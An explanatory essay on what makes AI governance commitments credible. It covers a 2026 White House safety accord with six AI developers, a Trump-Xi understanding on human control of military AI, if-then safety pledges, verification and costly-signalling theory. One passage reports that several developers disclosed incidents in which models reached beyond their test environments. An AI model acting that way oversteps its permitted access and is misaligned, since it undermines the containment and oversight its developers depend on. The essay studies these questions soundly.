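# Checkable commitments now or larger promises later: what makes AI governance commitments credible

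## What is the difference between a commitment that can be checked now and a larger promise for later?

Governments and the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make commitments about it. A commitment is a statement that binds, or claims to bind, the speaker's future conduct. For example, a company says it will test its models before release, or a government says it will keep AI out of certain weapons decisions. Many of these statements aren't legally binding, so their value depends on whether other people have reason to believe them. Anyone who negotiates over them eventually has to choose between a modest step that outsiders can check within weeks and a larger promise that falls due later. Two events of late 2026 are typical of this choice.

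On 3 December six companies agreed to dates for carrying out a voluntary safety accord they had signed with the White House in September. The broadcaster CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models.

Two weeks earlier, Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term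 for AI).

A promise to hire an auditor by the end of the month is a near-term verifiable commitment, meaning one that falls due within weeks or months and that someone other than its maker can check. On 1 January a journalist can ask OpenAI for the name of its auditor and then ring the auditor. The Trump-Xi understanding is a deferred promise, meaning a commitment that falls due later, either on a date or when some condition is met. Here the condition is a major military operation, so if neither country launches one for ten years, neither will have to keep the promise in that time. The understanding is also a much larger commitment, because human control over the decision to attack could conceivably prevent a war, whereas an auditor's contract changes little by itself.

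### Size, date, checkability and conditionality

The comparison combines four properties. Size is how much danger a commitment would remove if its maker kept it, which can only be judged roughly. The due date is when the maker has to act. Checkability is whether someone else can find out if the maker has acted. Conditionality is whether the duty depends on an event that may never happen. Small commitments are often early, checkable and unconditional, while large promises are often distant, conditional and hard to check, but the following AI examples, one of them hypothetical, combine the properties in other ways.

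| Commitment | Size | Due | Can an outsider check it? | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies hire external auditors | Small | 31 December 2026 | Yes | No |
| Sixteen companies write safety frameworks | Small to middling | A 2025 summit, months after the pledge | Yes | No |
| Developers ensure that their models do not hack other systems | Large | At once, with no end date | Some failures come to light; success is very hard to establish | No |
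| A great power keeps its civilian data centres out of military work (hypothetical) | Large | At once | Not reliably, with present tools | No |
| A developer withholds any model that could guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction until safeguards are ready | Very large | When such a model exists, if ever | In part | Yes |
| The US and China keep humans involved in major military operations | Very large | At each such operation | No stated means | Yes |

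The sixteen companies made their pledge in 2024. They announced that they would have frameworks for handling severe AI risks by the time of the AI Action Summit in France the following year, as the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, recorded in a primer on such policies. Nobody needs access to a company's computers to see whether it has published a document. The summit could have been five years away and the check would have been just as simple. (Whether the document is any good is a separate matter.)

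From the day they signed the September accord, its signatories had a duty to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Some failures do become known. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But a month without reported incidents proves very little, because there may have been none or nobody may have noticed them. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that a company is keeping this commitment, even though it already applies.

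A commitment's wording matters as much as its timing. Board committees are supposed to review each company's compliance with the accord, but the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" have one meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses the date can therefore say it tried. The Trump-Xi understanding is even harder to check. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation would be enough. Without those definitions, even an inspector with full access to both countries' command centres would not know what to look for. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not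 mention military decisions.

Even auditors are an incomplete check, because it is much easier to confirm that a company has hired one than to check what the auditor was hired to assess. On 3 December, the signatories themselves stressed that the standards for auditing internal controls still need development, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Outsiders may therefore learn who a company's auditor is well before anyone has settled what the auditor should measure. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

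### If-then commitments

If-then commitments, which have become especially common in AI policy, are deferred promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". The Carnegie Endowment primer works through an example about weapons of mass destruction.

The developer first names a "tripwire", the level of capability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. In the example, a model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises to release any such model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice. It also promises to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so closely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not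 release or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

To check a promise like this, an outsider has to establish whether the condition has been met and whether the safeguards work, and neither is easy. The ideal test of the condition would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could make the weapon, but that is too dangerous to run. Testers use easier substitutes, most often sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, so a poor score is somewhat reassuring. But the same model might do better with different prompts or additional tools, and a good score may reflect only memorised answers. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests indicate the capability is fairly near, without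 waiting for proof that it has arrived. To check the safeguards, a developer can have a "red team" of testers try to break them, and count them as sufficient only if the team fails.

A commitment is also easier to check when the developer writes down more of it beforehand. In 2024, OpenAI's policy allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's policy at the time left the company to decide case by case which safeguards suited which capability, so outsiders had less to check its conduct against than they did with OpenAI.

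### Checking, punishing and believing

Verification is how one party establishes whether another is complying. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a range from easy cases, such as a parent checking whether a child has brushed their teeth, to hard ones, such as a state monitoring a rival's nuclear arms, and places AI towards the hard end. The AI industry runs from chip factories through cloud computing to everyone who uses a model, and almost all the parties have reasons for secrecy. States worry that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry about losing the insights that keep them ahead. Developers generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but don't show them the training data or the weights.

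Harack thinks that computer science offers a way around the secrecy. One party can run an agreed program on its own private data and prove the result to another party, who learns nothing else. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a version of this. Harack considers present tools probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against a great power trying hard to cheat, and he expects a sturdier system to take a few more years of work. The data-centre example in the table is therefore not yet checkable, even though the duty would begin at once. A promise that nobody could verify in 2026 may still become verifiable before it falls due, if somebody builds the tools by then.

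Being able to detect a breach doesn't mean being able to punish it. If Meta has no external auditor on 1 January, anyone who asks can find that out. But the accord carries no penalty for missing the date, as Faisal (2026) observed in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also found no enforcement mechanism when the companies signed; "morally binding" was Trump's description. Meta would face some embarrassment and perhaps a less patient Congress. Conversely, a legislature can set an enormous fine for conduct that takes place in secret, but a regulator can't collect it unless the conduct is detected.

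Both matter because they affect credibility, which is how likely the other side thinks the speaker is to keep a commitment when keeping it requires a sacrifice. The sacrifice is essential to the definition because nobody needs to trust a promise to do what the speaker wants to do anyway. Credibility is also the listener's judgement, so it can be much lower than a government's sincerity warrants, or higher.

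Cheap talk is at the bottom of the scale. It is a statement that binds nobody, requires the speaker to give up nothing, and could be made just as easily by someone who did not mean it. A listener can learn from it only to the extent that the speaker has no reason to mislead. The Trump-Xi understanding is currently close to cheap talk. It has no text and no means of checking, and Bessent added that it would not affect the two countries' competition over AI.

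### Why people prefer one or the other

People who favour early, checkable steps argue that these steps provide evidence of how a company treats its word. By seeing whether it hires its auditor on time, others can learn a little about this before anything serious depends on it. A large promise for 2030 provides no such evidence in 2026. Early steps can also build habits. An internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee are standing arrangements, with staff who expect reports and will notice if they stop. If the company faced a harder demand next year, it would already have people whose job is to meet it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made roughly this case when he told reporters after the September signing that "this is a start".

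Supporters of larger promises for later reply that this is the wrong place to start. All six companies could meet every date in the December schedule and one of them could still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If the gravest dangers come from systems that do not exist yet, a commitment has to cover those systems to be of much use, and it cannot fall due before they exist. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that strong safeguards are expensive and difficult, so it makes little sense to demand them for models that pose no such risk. An if-then commitment requires them only if the dangerous capability appears. People who expect the capability, and therefore the safeguards, soon can sign the same text as people who think it will never appear and expect to pay for little more than some testing. A negotiator who accepts only what she can check this month may secure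 six auditors but no agreement on when to stop.

The ease of signing an if-then commitment is also a weakness. A developer that signs one today gives up almost nothing until the model in question exists, and by then the model may be the most valuable thing it owns, which would make the commitment harder to keep.

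## Why do sincere promises get broken when they fall due?

A government or company can make a promise in good faith, keep the same goals, and still have good reason to break it when it falls due. This is a commitment problem, in which a party would like to bind itself but both sides know it will have reason to back out later. The other side may therefore turn the offer down even if it is quite sure the promise is sincere.

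### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the government would have nothing to pay for. But people can foresee that once families live on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best option. So they build, and the government pays for the levees.

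Patents involve a similar promise. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage research, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could make it. A government that decided again at that point would cancel the patent, and inventors who expected this would invent less.

In both examples the promise is supposed to influence what people do before it falls due. Once they have acted, keeping it has only drawbacks for whoever made it. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the government chooses a policy in each period, and the public's decision in period one depends partly on the policy it expects in period two. The best plan at the outset takes that influence into account. By period two the public has already made its earlier decision, so a government choosing afresh ignores the influence and generally picks a different policy from the one it planned.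 Economists call the original plan time-inconsistent.

Sincere promises get broken because nothing makes tomorrow's policymakers consider how expectations about them affect decisions today. This can happen even when policymakers aren't short-sighted, since Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step. It doesn't require a conflict of interests either. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem by taking the choice away from the people who would otherwise build.

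If-then commitments have the same problem. By the time a dangerous model exists and the pause is due, the developer has already received any lighter regulation or goodwill that its promise earned.

### When one side grows stronger

Rivals have a further difficulty, because the balance of power between them can change after they make a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer. One of his answers is that states bluff about their strength and resolve, and the other is that they can't trust each other to keep the settlement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out when this distrust leads to war.

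Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently reduce the yield to 80. One state is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war would be 40 per cent this year and 70 per cent from next year on. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 60 per cent of 80, or 48 a year, and the rising state can expect 32. A permanent even split would give them 50 each, so both prefer it to fighting now.

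Next year, however, the rising state could expect 56 a year from a war, so it will no longer settle for 50. The declining state would then get at most 44 a year, so it does better by attacking now. Even if the rising state offered it the whole 100 this year, one good year would not make up for a long decline.

If the rising state's chance of winning were going to improve only to 60 per cent, it could demand 48 next year, leaving the declining state with 52 and no reason to attack. For patient states, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the share of value that war destroys and Δ is the change in the rising state's chance of winning. If war destroys one fifth of the value, the change must exceed 25 percentage points. The speed of the shift also matters, because in a slower shift the rising state has more time to compensate the declining state while it still has a reason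 to.

Neither state in this example has misjudged the other or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. He gave the example of Russia before the First World War, when German leaders worried about its growing military power. Russia might have liked to calm them by promising restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been able, and tempted, to push Austria further, so Fearon thought the promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He argued that this probably made Berlin readier to risk war, but didn't claim that it alone caused the war.

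A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up part of its new strength in advance. In classical European diplomacy, the other powers expected a state that gained territory to allow them compensating gains, and sometimes it did. This also supports early steps in AI negotiations, but only steps that reduce the later advantage, which hiring an auditor by 31 December doesn't do.

### A promise that becomes unsafe

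Most governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep their word even without a court to enforce it. A simple repeated game shows the limits of this incentive. Two parties promise to limit some dangerous AI activity. Each round, both receive 3 if both comply and 1 if both breach. If only one breaches, it receives 5. After any breach, cooperation ends for good.

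How much the parties care about later rounds is expressed by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.7, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 7 today. Permanent compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A party with a discount factor of 0.7 therefore keeps its promise, since complying is worth 10 and cheating about 7.3. If this party then gains a technological lead that raises the payoff from cheating to 12, cheating is worth about 14.3, and the threshold rises to (12 − 3)/(12 − 1) = 9/11, or about 0.82. The party now gains more by breaking its promise, although it didn't lie when it made the promise and is no less patient than before.

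A lead may also make the breakdown of cooperation less painful for the leader, which pushes the threshold higher still.

| Leader's position | Payoff from cheating once | Payoff per round after breakdown | Minimum δ for compliance | Does a party with δ = 0.7 comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Lead raises the gain from cheating | 12 | 1 | 0.82 | No |
| Lead also softens the breakdown | 12 | 2.5 | 0.95 | No |
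| Leader no longer needs cooperation | 12 | 3 | None below 1 | No |

Parties can break a promise well before the lead arrives. If both know it will arrive in round ten, they know cooperation will end then. They would lose no future cooperation by cheating in round nine, so they cheat, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. An uncertain date is less damaging. Suppose the lead has some chance of arriving in each round, and both parties see it and stop complying when it does. At δ = 0.7, the original promise holds as long as that chance stays below about 29 per cent a round.

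The game assumes that each party can see whether the other has complied, which is often untrue of AI. It also assumes that the victim of a breach can still retaliate. Fearon described two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter either of them, because a dead man can't retaliate.

### Power shifts and type shifts in AI

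Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. They focus on a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way across every kind of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide one, but a rival that expected AI to give the United States such an advantage might attack first, for the same reason as the declining state in Powell's model.

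Patell and Guest's *power-shift problem* is that a commitment has to hold in a world where the United States is much stronger than it is today. Penalties that look severe now may look trivial then. If AI brings enormous economic growth, for instance, the government might easily give up a sum of money that would have restrained it in 2026. In their model, a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the government's gain from domination. If domination is worth 1,000 and the penalty is 50, an aggressive government can promise restraint, wait until it has the advantage, then break the promise and accept the penalty.

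One response is to reduce the gain from breaking a promise, since it is hard to make the penalty large enough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) is driven by the expectation that whoever gets there first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they recommend greater resilience. If resilience reduced the harm the winner could do to everyone else, the leader would gain less from breaking its word, and a smaller penalty would be enough.

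The *type-shift problem* concerns motives. Fearon deliberately assumed that these never change, to show that promises can fail even so. In reality governments lose elections, officials move on, and the same leaders may want more once they can get more. Patell and Guest call a government's willingness to exploit an advantage its "type". If there is a probability *p* that a restrained government will turn aggressive, its rival holds off from attacking only if

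*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>,

where *c* is what war now would cost the rival and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what it would lose by being dominated later. If war costs 10 and domination costs 100, the rival can live with a 10 per cent chance of a change for the worse. If domination costs 1,000, it can live with only 1 per cent.

This makes a promise less credible the longer it takes to fall due. If a restrained government has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning aggressive, the chance that it will have done so passes 10 per cent in the sixth year. A rival that would accept a promise due next year might reasonably refuse the same promise due in ten years, even from a president it trusts completely.

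Companies face a commercial version of the power-shift problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who compete for a prize and share the danger of moving too fast. When they race, gaining a month is worth 8.3 per cent. Impatience and the shared danger explain only 0.75 points of that, and competition for the prize explains the rest. These figures assume that racing developers put half their computing power into research, so they are more an illustration of the incentive than a measurement of it. If one developer slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way. A company that sincerely promised to pause would therefore lose ground to its competitors by keeping its promise.

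But a lead doesn't always encourage cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop. In the pattern it describes, the firm behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Its lead lets it pause without immediately losing first place. Tied firms also pause unless they are too far past the safe level, in which case both race. The repeated game with a payoff of 12 leaves out this possibility because the cheat suffers no harm from the dangerous technology itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly found that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

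The party that falls behind in a race may be more likely to break a safety promise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind was associated with unsafe choices. The evidence is weak because the race was short and artificial, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. Still, it suggests that both leading and trailing can make a safety promise harder to keep.

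### Reputation

A government that breaks its word on AI may also find it harder to make agreements on other matters, such as trade, borders and debt. Suppose that in the repeated game a breach also ends other arrangements worth 2 a round to the leader. The leader's threshold then falls from 0.82 to 9/13, or about 0.69, and the party with a discount factor of 0.7 complies again, though only just. Some evidence suggests that this can work between real governments. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which concluded that "audience costs", the damage a leader suffers from publicly breaking a promise, can make assurances credible.

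But this depends on having an audience that is willing and able to punish a broken promise. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefits. Foreign governments can retaliate only if the United States still needs something from them, which a sufficiently dominant country might not. Patell and Guest think such a country would still lose something by breaking its promise, because if it could out-innovate its rivals, it would give up a lot by ruling them as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself. Reputation can therefore probably sustain a promise while a country's lead is modest, but is much less reliable if the lead becomes overwhelming.

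### Laws and institutions

A promise written into a statute stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, which would give opponents of an attack a formal opportunity to object. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and tightening the rules on reporting covert operations. Appointments are the weakest of these measures, because officials can be replaced and may behave differently when they have much more power.

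American war-powers law isn't an especially encouraging precedent. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and, without authorisation, to end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and that those in Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a proposed replacement that Congress never enacted, defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

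Lawyers could write a better definition, but a later Congress could repeal it. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another as an example of the commitment problem. He also showed that domestic politics can make the problem worse, because a faction that expects a successful war to keep it in office may choose to fight even when the country as a whole would do better from a settlement. Institutions therefore help most when several bodies must agree to break a promise and not all of them would gain from breaking it.

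### Partial reassurance

Patell and Guest also argue that a promise may not need to be fully credible. In their hardest case, a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to abuse it. Real rivals are unlikely to be certain of either. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If the rival would attack only above 10 per cent, a promise that lowers the last estimate to 40 per cent is enough to prevent a war. The promise also may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

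This is the most persuasive of the replies because it relies least on the promise. Its weakness is that the uncertainty may disappear. If AI progress makes a decisive advantage look likely and the United States looks certain to get it, the same estimated 40 per cent chance of abuse becomes a 40 per cent risk of domination. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain similarly made concessions while unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew confident that it could not satisfy him.

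Partial reassurance does not make a government more likely to keep its word. Because war would be worse, a rival may accept a promise that has a one-in-three chance of being broken. Avoiding war is a good reason not to attack, but a poor reason to give up something valuable in exchange for the promise.

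## What does a concession made today show about future conduct?

A concession made today might help a government estimate how likely the other side is to keep a promise, but a party that plans to break its word later also wants to be trusted now, so it may make the same concession. Signalling theory addresses this problem. In a 1973 model, the economist Michael Spence showed that employers can learn something about a worker's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able students find it harder to finish. The degree is then a costly signal, an act that people believe because a different kind of party would lose more than it gained by copying it.

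### The separating condition

Suppose a government doesn't know whether its rival is restrained or plans to exploit the government's trust. That trust is worth 10 to a restrained rival, which only wants peace, and 30 to an exploiter, which gets the same peace and a chance to take another 20 later.

The rival offers to build an institute for testing AI to show that it means well. The institute would cost the same whether the rival is restrained or an exploiter. If it costs 6, a restrained rival comes out 4 ahead and an exploiter 24 ahead. Either would build it, so the government learns nothing about which type it faces. A more expensive institute wouldn't help, because at a cost of 15 a restrained rival would give up, while an exploiter would still gain 15.

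Now suppose the rival offers to move its most powerful AI chips to a neutral country, which will seize them if the rival attacks anyone. A restrained rival loses 6 from slower connections and higher bills. An exploiter loses the same 6, plus the 20 it hoped to take from this government and another 9 it could have taken from other countries. Its total loss is 35, which is more than the government's trust is worth.

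| Concession | Cost to a restrained rival | Cost to an exploiter | Who would make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest institute | 6 | 6 | Both |
| Grand institute | 15 | 15 | Only the exploiter |
| Enormous institute | 35 | 35 | Neither |
| Chips moved to a neutral country | 6 | 35 | Only the restrained rival |

A concession distinguishes a party that will stay restrained from one that will exploit trust only if the restrained party loses less by conceding than it gains from being trusted, while the exploiter loses more than it gains. If both would lose the same amount, no size of concession can distinguish them unless the restrained party values trust more. An early concession is therefore not informative just because the party making it gives something up.

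The same test applies to the auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire by 31 December. The fee is about the same for a careful company as for a reckless one, and both can easily afford it. But an auditor who can read every test result and incident log is a much bigger problem for a company with something to hide. If the auditor sees only what the company chooses to show, a reckless company can hire one as readily as a careful one.

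Few concessions fully separate restrained parties from exploiters, but Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal is still useful if honest parties are only more likely than dishonest ones to send it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival is restrained, and that 90 per cent of restrained rivals but only 30 per cent of exploiters would make a particular concession. If the rival makes it, the observer should raise the estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If the rival refuses, the estimate should fall to 12.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of exploiters would make the concession too, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent whether or not the rival makes it.

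### Four kinds of cost

In a 1997 article, Fearon described two ways to make a signal credible. A party can tie its hands, for example by making a promise in public, so that it will suffer more if it later breaks the commitment. It loses nothing if it keeps its word. A party can also sink costs by spending money now that it can't recover, whatever it does later. The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued for tying one's own hands. Patell and Guest recall his paradox that a party may have to restrict itself before it can restrain an opponent. A government that could make itself unable to attack would have more to offer a frightened rival than its word, which is all it can offer while it is free to change its mind.

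Quek (2020) observed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the cost falls and whether it depends on the party's later conduct. Treating these as separate questions gives two more kinds. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the party does, like the upkeep of a building. Reducible costs fall now, but the party recovers some of them if it does what it said it would. In 2023 CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gave AI examples of all four in its report *Decoding Intentions*.

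| Type of cost | When does the party pay? | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Instalment | Later | No | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

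Knowing a signal's type isn't enough to tell whether an exploiter would copy it. A testbed costs everyone the same, so it resembles the institute. Chip accounting takes the same staff to run in any data centre, but it could also expose a government that is training a secret model, a risk that only cheats face. Most real signals mix costs in this way, as Quek found with threats. The openness that makes them informative can also conflict with privacy and security, a tension that CSET's *Decoding Intentions* lists among the trade-offs of signalling.

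A particular weakness of instalment costs is that a party can often stop paying them. A government that promises to fund chip accounting for ten years has therefore made another deferred promise, and Quek notes that the government may need to tie its hands to make that promise credible.

Reducible costs are easiest to see in a threat. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he added that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation did little to help win a battle, but it reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war, so it was most useful to a government that might fight one. A promise of restraint needs the opposite, a cost that the party recovers by keeping the peace.

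### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Reassurance means convincing another party that one does not intend to exploit it, whereas a leader who makes a threat wants to look more willing to fight. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled reassurance as a problem of trust, in which neither party knows whether the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy party likes mutual cooperation best, and an untrustworthy one would rather cheat while the other cooperates.

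Suppose a trustworthy party gets a payoff of 4 if both sides cooperate, 3 if it alone cheats, 2 if both cheat and 0 if only the other side cheats. It expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate and an untrustworthy one to cheat. If it puts the chance that its partner is trustworthy at *p*, it expects 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cheating, so it should cooperate only if *p* is at least two thirds. Two trustworthy parties who each put the chance at 50 per cent will therefore cheat each other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A concession that raised each side's estimate to 75 per cent would prevent this.

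Kydd's example of such a concession is a trade treaty that comes before a more important security treaty. By keeping the first, the parties reassure each other enough to attempt the second. How much they learn depends on what an exploiter would give up by keeping the trade treaty. An exploiter that could gain 5 by cheating on trade and 30 by cheating on security will keep the trade treaty and wait to cheat on security. If cheating on trade would gain 40 instead, the trade treaty would be a much better test, but an honest party would take a much greater risk by signing it.

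Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. A rising state's threats become more believable as it gains power, while its good behaviour may only show that it is still weak (the power-shift problem). Honest parties also give up more to reassure than to threaten. A leader who means to carry out a public threat loses nothing by making it, but a peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to every other country, including those outside the deal. Peaceful states may therefore offer only small gestures, which hostile states can easily copy. Even a fair arms-control treaty may reveal little, because a hostile state will sign if it expects to gain at least as much as its rival. Signing is informative only if the treaty favours the other side, and a peaceful state may reasonably refuse such terms.

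It can also be difficult to tell which of a state's aims its behaviour reflects. States that make threats have reason to be frank about what they want most, so that their rivals concede it. But a hostile state trying to seem harmless will say that its aggression concerns something its rival doesn't care about. In the 1930s, for example, Germany said it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. Observers can also mistake a state with compatible aims for a hostile one. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere, but their wider aims turned out to be largely compatible. AI concessions can be just as hard to interpret. A developer that promptly reports hacking incidents may care about security, or about its business customers, and neither motive is much help in predicting whether it would pause a profitable model.

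Yoder bases his comparison mainly on signals that other scholars have described, and he accepts that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. He also allows that reassurance is possible.

### Audience costs

A public promise binds a leader only if somebody punishes the leader for breaking it and the other side expects this. Such punishment is called an audience cost, and political scientists have mostly studied it in connection with threats. In 2007 Michael Tomz tested in a survey experiment whether citizens punish their own leader for escalating a crisis and then backing down. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) puts the question to the other side of the dispute.

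In one experiment, 1,404 American adults considered an imaginary Country A that objected to a US military base in a neighbouring country. Country A's leader did nothing about the base, but in some versions had first threatened to remove it by force. Participants then judged whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made the empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. This counts against the theory that democracies can make more credible threats because their voters can remove a leader.

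Historical evidence for audience costs is much weaker. Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Quek cites, studied a dozen great-power crises and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. In the Cuban crisis, a common example among the theory's supporters, he found that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics. Critics also object that leaders rarely state threats clearly enough to incur audience costs, since a leader who may want to back down has good reason to be vague. Takei and colleagues reply that case studies probably understate the effect. If a threat carries high audience costs, the other side may give way before a crisis begins, so historians who study crises will miss the threats that worked. This is plausible, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove with historical evidence.

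Experiments have produced mixed results on whether voters punish leaders who break promises of peace. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, and Quek found a similar effect in 2017. A 2023 replication of the Levy study did not find the effect.

Foreign audiences may be more reliable. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults to imagine a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. He told half of them that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Among those told this about China, the share who expected to believe its future commitments was 18 percentage points lower. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points, just short of statistical significance. Takei also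 asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government, and trust in its citizens. Only three of the eight results (four per country) showed a significant loss, and people who no longer believed a government were often still willing to deal with it.

Patell and Guest cite Takei's survey experiment in support of assurances. But Takei measured the damage after a broken promise and left open whether the prospect of that damage makes a promise more believable. A breach of the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI might not cause such damage, because outsiders would first have to agree that a breach had occurred.

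### Do people respond to cost?

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

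| Type of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost (2) | At high cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low-cost signals were no better than free ones when the costs were sunk, tied the sender's hands or came in instalments. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might do harm by revealing that the sender wasn't willing to send a bigger one. The slightly lower averages at low cost are consistent with this, though none of the drops is statistically significant. High costs clearly helped when they were sunk or tied the sender's hands, but high instalment costs did not significantly beat a free signal. Only reducible costs, the fourth kind, helped at both low and high levels.

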